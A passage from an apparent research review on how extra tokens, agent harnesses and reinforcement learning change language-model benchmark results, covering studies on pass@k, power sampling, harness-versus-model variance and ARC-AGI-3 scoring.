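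The institute had already collected results with feedback for two cybersecurity benchmarks, which bring the total to seven. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. On the other benchmark, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because the later steps were too hard for it, and the newer Mythos Preview had levelled off after completing most of the attack.

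These curves show what a model can reach, which may be more than a user would get. Even in the condition without feedback, the researchers gave a run full credit if any of its submissions was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Results on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models kept correct answers once they found them. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

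Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the success rate rose from the first submission to the best result by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. A model told that its answer is wrong can keep trying, but someone with a real question of this kind rarely has an answer key. For code, tests can often provide the feedback. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where the success rate rose by 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it.

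Many runs stopped improving long before they used up their tokens. The harness ended a run when a second language model judged three consecutive submissions equivalent. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third used the whole budget. A larger budget can do little for a model that keeps returning to the same answer, but starting over might help.

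McFadyen and colleagues therefore compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget. If a run with budget B solves a problem with probability p(B), then at least one of ten runs with budget B/10 solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p(B/10))^10. If the long run has a 50% chance, the ten short runs do better when each has more than about a 6.7% chance. Short runs easily reach that rate when a tenth of the budget is enough for a serious attempt, but they can't when every solution needs most of the budget.

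On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget into short runs raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%, and splitting began to help at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and didn't help until the total budget reached 9–10 million tokens. These are pass@10 figures, so they again assume that someone can identify a correct answer. The gain from splitting was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from weaker models to stronger ones.

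McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound because they used one simple harness and left out methods such as verifier-guided search. More computation can also make results worse. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) compared nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

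Early experiments with GPT-4 suggested that training mattered more than the agent software. In a 2024 comparison on 195 moderately easy tasks, evaluators put successive versions of GPT-4 into the same simple harness. OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to 30%. The evaluators then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the rate to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evaluators had spent only a day or two writing prompts for the base model, which probably made the gain from post-training look larger. The final 8 points also did not come from inference-time changes alone, because the second model had to be trained.

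Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in September 2026 with far more data. They ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times per task. Each model ran in Terminus-2, a general harness that offers only a command line, and in its own developer's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). Their statistical model gave every benchmark its own baseline and estimated an average effect for each model and each harness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects had a range of 0.451, 5.2 times the harness effects' range of 0.087.

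In public results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, scores typically varied more across harnesses than across models. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the best and worst scores of every model that appeared with at least two harnesses. The median gap was 15.6 percentage points, compared with 12.0 points when they held the harness fixed and compared models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine harnesses and resolved between 168 and 317 of the issues, depending on the harness.

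*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites three even larger gaps, of 34 to 48 points, from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, but sampling error with that many tasks would not normally produce a gap of 34 points. The difference between the two harnesses explains more, because SWE-Agent has an interface built for editing code repositories and HAL Generalist is a multi-purpose agent. The comparison shows how much a specialised harness can raise scores over a general one on the work it was built for.

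*Agent Evaluation Reliability* counts 24 models and 26 model–harness pairs for this benchmark in its copy of the leaderboard data. At most two of those models can have run under both harnesses, so the three published gaps presumably come from a different version of the data.

The medical study by Wang and colleagues can compare the two effects on the same terms, because every model ran under every harness. Squaring each component of the scores and adding it up over all the results gives a sum of squares. Because the design has no gaps, these sums add up exactly to the total variation:

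SS_total = SS_model + SS_harness + SS_interaction + SS_run

Dividing each sum by the total gives the shares reported earlier, including 58% for the model and 12% for the harness. These are averages, and the shares vary widely by type of task. On questions about long patient histories, where the harness determines which part of the record the model sees, the harness accounted for 25% of the variance by itself and 40% together with the interaction. On clinical data workflows, variation between runs accounted for 40%, more than the model's 36%, because agents rarely succeeded.

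The same sums of squares show whether scores vary more across harnesses or across models. With N results in total, the average variance across harnesses for a fixed model is (SS_harness + SS_interaction)/N, and the average variance across models for a fixed harness is (SS_model + SS_interaction)/N. Both include the interaction, so it affects their ratio but not which is larger. With all five models included, changing the harness produced 0.18 to 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model, depending on the kind of task.

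### Why the answers differ

The size of the model effect depends heavily on which models are compared. Shi and colleagues included models ranging from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-5-nano, a much smaller and cheaper model, and such a wide range will make the model effect large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* limits its claim about the importance of harnesses to long tasks and leading models of similar strength. It cites results on SWE-bench Pro in which six such models differed by only 4.9 points under one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code.

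The medical data show the same dependence within one experiment. On the patient-history questions, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much when only the three models in the study's main results were. Leaving out two models therefore changed which source of variance was larger.

Shi and colleagues also reported results on 82 difficult tasks from their collection, with one attempt per task for each pair of model and harness. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% in Codex and 19.5% in Terminus-2. The three strongest models scored between 11.0% and 19.5% in Terminus-2, so changing the harness affected GPT-5.5's score as much as the gap between the highest and lowest of those three. In their developers' own harnesses, the same models scored between 13.4% and 28.0%, and the choice of model mattered more than the harness.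 GPT-5.5's two scores differ by seven tasks, too few to estimate the harness's effect precisely.

The harnesses also differ in number and quality. Shi and colleagues used four, all working and maintained. The SWE-bench entries include 34 harnesses from 2023 to 2025, some of them early experiments. A larger collection also tends to have a wider gap between best and worst, even if the typical differences are the same. This slightly inflates the model effect relative to the harness effect in Shi and colleagues' comparison, which had eight models and four harnesses. If both effects were normally distributed with equal spread, the range across eight models would be about 1.4 times as wide as the range across four harnesses, which accounts for only a small part of the 5.2-fold difference.

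Averages can also hide harness effects that run in opposite directions. On the 82 difficult tasks, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better in their developers' own harnesses. Three open-weight models, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3, did better in Terminus-2 than in Claude Code, but only by one or two tasks each, so each result is weak evidence on its own.

Another weakness of public leaderboards is that nobody assigned the models to the harnesses. Teams chose which model to use, adapted their software to it and decided whether to submit the result. Liu and colleagues could identify a single model for only 61 of 134 entries, and those entries cover 55 of the 1,020 possible combinations of 34 harnesses and 30 models. The records don't reliably include the number of attempts a system made per issue, so part of an apparent harness effect could come from repeated sampling.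 Liu and colleagues therefore report associations and don't claim that the harnesses caused the differences.

They also fitted a formula in which each harness and each model adds a fixed amount to the score. It matched the scores closely (R² = 0.989), but it had 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 scores to fit, so the match is poor evidence that the effects add up. Direct comparisons suggest that they often don't. In six of nine cases, the advantage of one harness over another depended significantly on the model, and in two of those, the ranking of the two harnesses reversed between models.

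Scores also vary between repeated runs of the same model and harness. Five such pairs appear more than once on SWE-bench Verified, with a median gap of 5.4 points between entries for the same pair. One pair resolved 198, 277 and 314 issues on different dates. The teams may have changed their software between submissions, so these gaps don't measure chance alone, but they do show that a harness's name does not identify a fixed procedure. Even in a better-controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues could distinguish the best harness from the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type.

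Together, the controlled studies suggest that the model matters more than the harness when the models differ widely and the harnesses are all competent. The harness can matter as much or more when the models are close in strength, or when one harness lacks something the task needs. On Shi and colleagues' difficult tasks, for example, runs under Terminus-2, which has no built-in image or web tools, reached the time limit without an answer 42% of the time, compared with 26% in the other harnesses. Outside researchers can therefore gain a great deal by replacing a poor harness with a competent one, but refining it further will probably bring smaller and less predictable gains.

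Adding more tasks would not resolve the disagreement by itself. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how consistently a benchmark would rank models if someone repeated it with different tasks and harnesses. Even with unlimited tasks, this reliability cannot exceed

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance from particular matches between models and harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If the two variances were equal, two harnesses would limit reliability to 0.67 and four would limit it to 0.80. The benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard have only two or three harnesses each. With that coverage, the paper estimates that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10.

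## What reinforcement learning adds to the weights

Olmo 3's last stage of training was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on answers that can be checked automatically. Researchers disagree about whether this mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do or adds abilities that no practical amount of sampling would find. In the first case, someone with only the model from before this stage could reproduce much of the gain by sampling more answers or searching among them. In the second, they would need the trained weights.

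### From checked answers to new weights

Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is similar to the method used to train Olmo 3. In both methods, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, a program checks them, and the trainer makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. Unlike Olmo 3's training, standard GRPO also divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

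This division makes rare successes count for more. If m of G answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of √((G − m)/m) and each wrong one gets −√(m/(G − m)). With eight answers, a single correct one gets 2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only 0.38.

A group in which every answer fails still contributes nothing to the update. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, work out how often a group contains both a success and a failure. If the model solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, this probability is

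q = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time gives a usable group 99% of the time. The rate falls to about 8% for a problem it solves 1% of the time, and to less than 0.1% for one it solves 0.01% of the time. A problem that the model never solves gives no usable groups, however long the training lasts.

This argument applies to each problem in isolation. But updates from problems the model solves change the same weights, so they can raise or lower its chances of solving a problem that gave no signal. Much of the disagreement is about how large this indirect effect can be.

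### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

The current debate began in 2025 with a paper by Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. According to Yang's summary in *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the hundreds. When Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the problems that only the trained model solved made up 0–1% of the total.

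Training can raise a model's accuracy with one attempt while lowering its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and a harder one on 2%, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0.05%. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 11% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model has only a 12% chance of solving the harder one, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 56%.

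*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar crossover with a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With one attempt per problem, the trained version scored 19.8% and the base model 10.3%. With 128 attempts, the scores were closer, at 57.1% and 52.5%, and with 256 they were nearly level, at 61.4% and 61.6%.

However, scores at such large k overstate a weak model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models do not guess uniformly, but some of the base model's successes after many attempts may still come from faulty reasoning. The crossover is good evidence that training redistributes a model's chances of success, but weaker evidence that the base model could already reason its way to all those answers.

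### Power sampling

If training only makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model should have the same effect. Karan and Du tested this idea in *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025). Their method, power sampling, aims to draw each complete answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the base model assigns to x. They used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

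Lowering the sampling temperature, a standard way to favour likelier tokens, does something similar but one token at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, an answer can begin with A, which has one continuation, or with B, which has two. The complete answer starting with A has probability 0.40, and the two starting with B have 0.30 each. Power sampling raises each complete answer's probability to the fourth power and then adds, so A gets a weight of 0.40⁴ = 0.0256, B gets 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴ = 0.0162, and A is picked 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling adds first, which gives B a weight of 0.60⁴ = 0.1296, so it picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling favours an opening that leads to one very likely answer over an opening that leads to many less likely ones.

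Nobody can compute p(x)^α for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which improves a sample through repeated random changes:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The software replaces the old text x with the new text x′ with probability min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)]}. Here q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. Including it corrects for texts that the model would propose more often anyway.
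4. After ten proposals, the model adds another block and the process repeats, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

Power sampling works without training or an answer key, using only the model's own probabilities, which anyone running an open-weight model can read. Most of its computation goes to rewriting. Each proposal rewrites about half of the text so far, so with N proposals per block, blocks of B tokens and a final answer of T tokens, the model writes about NT²/(4B) tokens, or NT/(4B) times the length of the answer. For the average MATH-500 answer of 679 tokens, with N = 10 and B = 192, the multiplier is 8.84. It grows with the length of the answer, and with the same settings it would be about 85 for an answer of 6,500 tokens. Karan and Du estimate that running the method on a set of problems takes about as much computation as generating the answers for one pass of GRPO over a set of the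 same size. However, power sampling requires this extra computation for every answer, while training is done only once.

| Accuracy with one final answer (%) | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
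| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on maths for both Qwen models and beat it on programming. Some of these results are weaker evidence for power sampling than they look. The GRPO models had trained only on maths, not on programming. GRPO also barely improved Phi-3.5-mini on maths and made it worse at programming, so beating that version is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points, compared with 25.2 for power sampling.

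### Later tests of power sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B, using the original study's α and number of proposals. They compared it with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a stronger baseline than the unsharpened sampling in that study. Power sampling improved accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but this was only 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-4B-Base, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 84.4%.

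On the harder AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain:

| Accuracy with one answer (%) | Ordinary sampling | Most probable token each time | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

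Long answers seem to be part of the problem. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated phrases are very probable text, so a method that favors probable text can get stuck repeating them. Better settings might help, since Zhang and colleagues tested only one configuration, with a limit of 8,192 tokens.

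The two studies also disagree about variety. Karan and Du found that power sampling solved more MATH-500 problems than the base model with a moderate number of attempts per problem, and matched it with a large number. In the later test with Qwen3-4B, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once in eight runs, while ordinary sampling solved 408. Zhang and colleagues cite Talwar and colleagues (2026), who found that best-of-N selection recovers most of power sampling's gains. Power sampling therefore nearly matches trained models on moderately difficult maths with the models in the original study, but the later test did not reproduce this result with other models or on harder problems.

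A wider range of methods can bring the base model closer to the trained one if it is allowed several attempts. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, compared base and trained versions of open models under ordinary sampling, beam search, tree search and resampling. They first tested both versions of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 with the same sampling settings. With up to four attempts, the trained version did better under all 24 settings. The base version matched or beat it under two settings with eight attempts, and under 13 with sixteen.

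Sun and colleagues then let the base model use a different method and a different number of attempts from the trained model. The number of attempts it needed to match the trained model followed the rule N_base ≈ αN_trained^β, with fitted constants α and β. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rule predicted the trained model's scores with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. This supports the view that training reduces the number of attempts needed. But the scores are pass@k, so a match assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer, and on AIME the base models scored too low to test the rule well.

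### Training on problems the model could not solve

Cai and colleagues tried to get around the missing signal by giving the model worked solutions to some hard problems. Their curriculum has three rounds, each beginning with 256 attempts at every training problem. Problems that take 33 to 256 attempts to solve form a "Frontier" group, and those still unsolved form a "Beyond" group. In each round, a teacher model writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, and the researchers fine-tune the student on them. They then run ordinary GRPO on a mix of hard problems and enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

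They ran this on five open models of 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across the five models, the starting versions failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of those at least once.

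The number of unsolved problems fell only to 350 because 38 problems went from solved to unsolved. Chance would move some problems in both directions. If a model solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts, all 256 attempts fail about 28% of the time, and a fresh set of attempts could then make the problem look newly solved. But chance alone can't explain a net drop of 188 problems.

The cause of the change is less clear. The teacher's solutions contain information that the student did not produce, and no run in the study separates their effect from that of the later reinforcement learning. Part of the gain may also come from the model finishing more of its answers. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason at length, yet with one attempt it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and only 15.2% of MATH-500 in this study. A tight limit on output length could produce such low scores,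 and Cai and colleagues do not state the limit they used. Their one-attempt scores also differ between tables (63.9% and 46.1% for the same curriculum-trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500), so the results with 256 attempts are safer evidence.

Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of problems a model can solve, as Yue and colleagues described, but the effect depends on the model. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 for Qwen3-8B by 24.4 points on AIME 2025 and 4.7 points on MATH-500, slightly more than the curriculum did. It lowered pass@256 for Llama-3.1-8B by 10.0 and 18.2 points on the same tests.

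### New skills from more reliable steps

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that improving existing skills can create new ones. If a problem needs M independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability s, it solves the whole problem with probability s^M. At s = 0.3, the model solves a five-step problem 0.24% of the time, and 128 attempts would usually all fail. If training on single steps raises s to 0.7, the model solves the same problem 17% of the time, although it was never rewarded for solving a five-step problem.

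They tested this on four invented systems of rules, which the models could not have memorised. One imitates a cipher machine whose state is three letters. Two states are combined by adding their letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. They trained the models only on single combinations like this one, with 3,200 examples per system, and tested them on chains of two to five combinations.

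The test included problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of these problems had a success rate of at least 12.5%, and the average success rate among that 22.6% was about 60%. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also correlated with its accuracy on whole problems, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. No stronger model wrote solutions, so these results are cleaner evidence than the curriculum study's results that reinforcement learning can indirectly make an unsolved problem solvable. The grading accepted only exact matches, so some of the gain may have come from learning the required answer format.

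The training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had previously done well, while Qwen models mostly kept their skills. Training maximises average reward, so it can leave models worse at a few kinds of problem if they improve enough on others.

Whether such a result counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the comparison allows. The base model in the five-step example has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 285 attempts and a 95% chance in about 1,230. With 128 attempts, training appears to have created the ability, while with a few thousand it appears only to have made it more reliable. On a 20-step problem, raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the success rate from about one in 29 billion to 12%. No one could match that by drawing whole answers from the base model, although a search that checked each step might. Real solutions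 do not consist of independent steps, and models can notice and fix mistakes, so the calculation only shows how large the effect could be.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Two studies from October 2026 measure the parts of the gain separately. Yang, an independent researcher, compared 20 published models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights with their versions from before reinforcement learning. All the starting versions could already reason at length, so the comparison shows what the training adds to a reasoning model rather than to one that has only been pre-trained. Each model wrote eight answers per problem under a fixed token limit.

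Yang splits the change in one-attempt accuracy into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the tokens run out. Reliability is the gain from finished answers being right more often. Reach starts with the gain on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. To remove much of the effect of luck, Yang then subtracts the starting model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

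For the problems outside the reach group, let f be the share of answers that finish and c the share of finished answers that are correct. Accuracy is f × c, and the change splits into

finishing = (f_trained − f_start) × c_trained

reliability = f_start × (c_trained − c_start)

If training raises f from 50% to 80% and c from 60% to 70%, accuracy rises from 30% to 56%. The formula attributes 21 of those 26 points to finishing and 5 to reliability. Three of the 21 points come from the interaction between the two changes, and the formula assigns them to finishing by convention.

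At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the starting models often ran out of tokens, and finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. More tokens could replace much of this training. On physics problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. On problems chosen in the same way at 8,000 tokens, more tokens raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, below the trained models' 65%.

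Results were different at the token limits developers used in training. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model finished at least 93% of its physics answers at that limit. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points, while finishing more answers added only 0.2. The gains were larger on recent competition maths, which is closer to what the models had trained on. In cases where the starting models finished at least 90% of their maths answers, greater reliability on problems that both versions finished added 8.1 points.

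Reach was small, at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and maths sets. Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. Most disappeared when the starting model had more attempts or the trained model had to repeat its success, and others differed only in how the answer was written, leaving five cases. Yang then used a language model to look for the step that made the trained model's answer right, on a random sample of problems that the starting model sometimes solved. It identified 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in the starting model's answers. For 17 of them, the starting model had also written the step in wrong answers but had not carried it through.

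The strict definition of reach keeps the figure low. A problem does not count if the starting model ran out of tokens on even one of its eight attempts. Counting unfinished attempts as failures would raise the net reach of one model, ProRL v2, to 6.7 points. The main physics set also left out problems that another model had never solved, although a harder set without this filter gave a net reach of only −0.6 to 1.8 points. Two of the published models, QuestA and KnowRL, trained with hints, much as the curriculum uses a teacher, and their net reach was at most 1.8 points. That makes it less likely that a little guidance reliably enables models to solve many new problems, but neither model followed the procedure that Cai and colleagues used.

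### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked which of a trained model's token choices produce its gain over the base model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. They sampled each token from the base model unless the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, in which case they used the trained model's.

When the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy on the 120 AIME problems rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone scored 19.3%. The combination therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so about 250 tokens per answer came from the trained model. Each of these tokens also changed the context for everything the base model wrote after it.

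Further tests separated the contributions of different tokens:

| Change to the base model | Accuracy with one answer (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Start every answer with "Alright" | 13.2 |
| Same opening, then the base model's own top choice where the two models differ | 14.7 |
| Same opening, then the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4 |
| Insert "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5 |

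The trained model almost always began with "Alright, I have this problem", and supplying just the first word recovered 35% of the gain. This takes almost no extra compute at inference time, but someone has to see the trained model's output to know which word to use. Inserting "Wait", which the trained model often writes before checking its work, more than halved accuracy. The word helps when there is something to check, but a fixed rule also inserts it where the reasoning is sound. In answers to problems that the base model had failed, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, so most of the useful choices have no visible marker that a simple rule could copy.

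The mixed procedure also avoided much of the loss of variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically significant. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate how useful its choices are. But the procedure needs the trained weights because it runs both models for every token, and it cannot show that the base model was unable to make those choices itself.

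The October studies suggest that this kind of training mostly improves how a model uses steps it can already write, but they do not show that an inference-time procedure can replace the training. More tokens made up for unfinished answers, and more attempts recovered many correct answers, but power sampling recovered little of the gain on hard problems. The trained weights hold useful information about which step to take and when, and none of the general procedures tested here supplied all of it.

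### The scale of the experiments

Outside researchers can study this training-time mechanism. Yang needed only published weights and the computing power to run them. Sun and colleagues used about 461 GPU-hours for their most detailed comparison, and Wang and colleagues trained models of up to 12 billion weights for just 100 steps. Such experiments remain possible despite secrecy at the leading laboratories, as long as developers keep releasing open models from before and after training.

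The same modest scale limits how far the results apply to frontier systems. Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, and the tests were mainly short problems with known answers. Leading laboratories can train for much longer, on tasks with many actions, where small gains in reliability would compound across steps. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, reported that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang found almost no relation between the number of training steps and reach (a correlation of 0.13), but the 20 models also differed in their data and methods.

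Net reach may be greater in larger models. On the main physics set, it was between −0.7 and 0.7 points for models of up to 4 billion weights, and between 0.9 and 1.3 points for those of 7 billion and above. The evidence is weak, since the 32-billion-weight model's net reach fell from 1.3 points to 0.4 under a different grading method. Repeating the comparison on a frontier model would require its weights from before and after reinforcement learning, and only the developers have both for the leading commercial models.

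## Mechanisms that need both training and an inference-time procedure

A developer training a model to act as an agent has to choose a harness for the training runs, and the model learns to work with whatever that harness keeps in context, such as the model's own earlier reasoning or a summary of old turns. The same weights may do much worse under a different harness. The best public evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games on which several groups tested leading models with different harnesses in 2026.

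### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks, introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to arrange the ghosts to hold switches open. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

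The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the system completes it in a actions, the level earns

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level that isn't completed gets nothing. Within a game, level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and the game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game the weights add to 21, so completing only the first two levels gives at most 3/21, or 14.3%, and completing the first five gives at most 15/21, or 71.4%. The final score is the average over all games.

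ARC Prize's scoring rules count only moves in the game as actions, not reasoning steps or tool calls. A harness that lets a model think longer, or try out moves in a simulation it has written, can therefore raise the score without penalty. The benchmark measures how efficiently a system uses experience, but provides little information about its efficiency with computation.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones for a competition. The public games are easier than the others according to the benchmark's original paper, but harder than the semi-private ones according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. Scores on the public and semi-private games are therefore not comparable. When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

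### What the two official harnesses keep

A single board takes 4,096 characters as text, so the history of a game soon becomes too long. ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses that handle long histories differently.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It sends the model the earlier boards and the model's visible replies, but not the model's private reasoning. Once the history passes 175,000 characters (about 40 boards), the harness drops the oldest turns. The instructions say that the model can include information to carry forward in each reply, so it can keep notes if it repeats them before the turns containing them are dropped.

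The Provider Adapter harness uses two context features that each company designed for its own models. Retained reasoning sends the model's private reasoning from earlier turns back to it with each new request, and compaction summarises the old turns.

Suppose a model works out after 20 moves that blue blocks cannot cross a yellow line, and plans to push them around it. If the harness discards the model's reasoning, on the next turn the model sees only the boards and a reply such as "move right". It has to infer the rule again, which uses more tokens and may lead to a different plan. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the rule and the plan are still in the context. Fifty moves later, truncation will have removed the boards that revealed the rule, but a good summary will still include the rule.

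In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported the effect of retained reasoning and compaction on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings enabled, when it also used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company uses both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex, and says of them, "This is how our models are trained".

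OpenAI's experiment cannot establish that the 25-point gain depends on both training and the harness, though that statement suggests it does. OpenAI ran one set of weights under two harnesses. Measuring how training and the harness interact would also require a version of the model trained without these settings. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to recommend the settings, which are features of its newer API.

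### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports results for OpenAI's next flagship model on the semi-private games. Each score comes from a single run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
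| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

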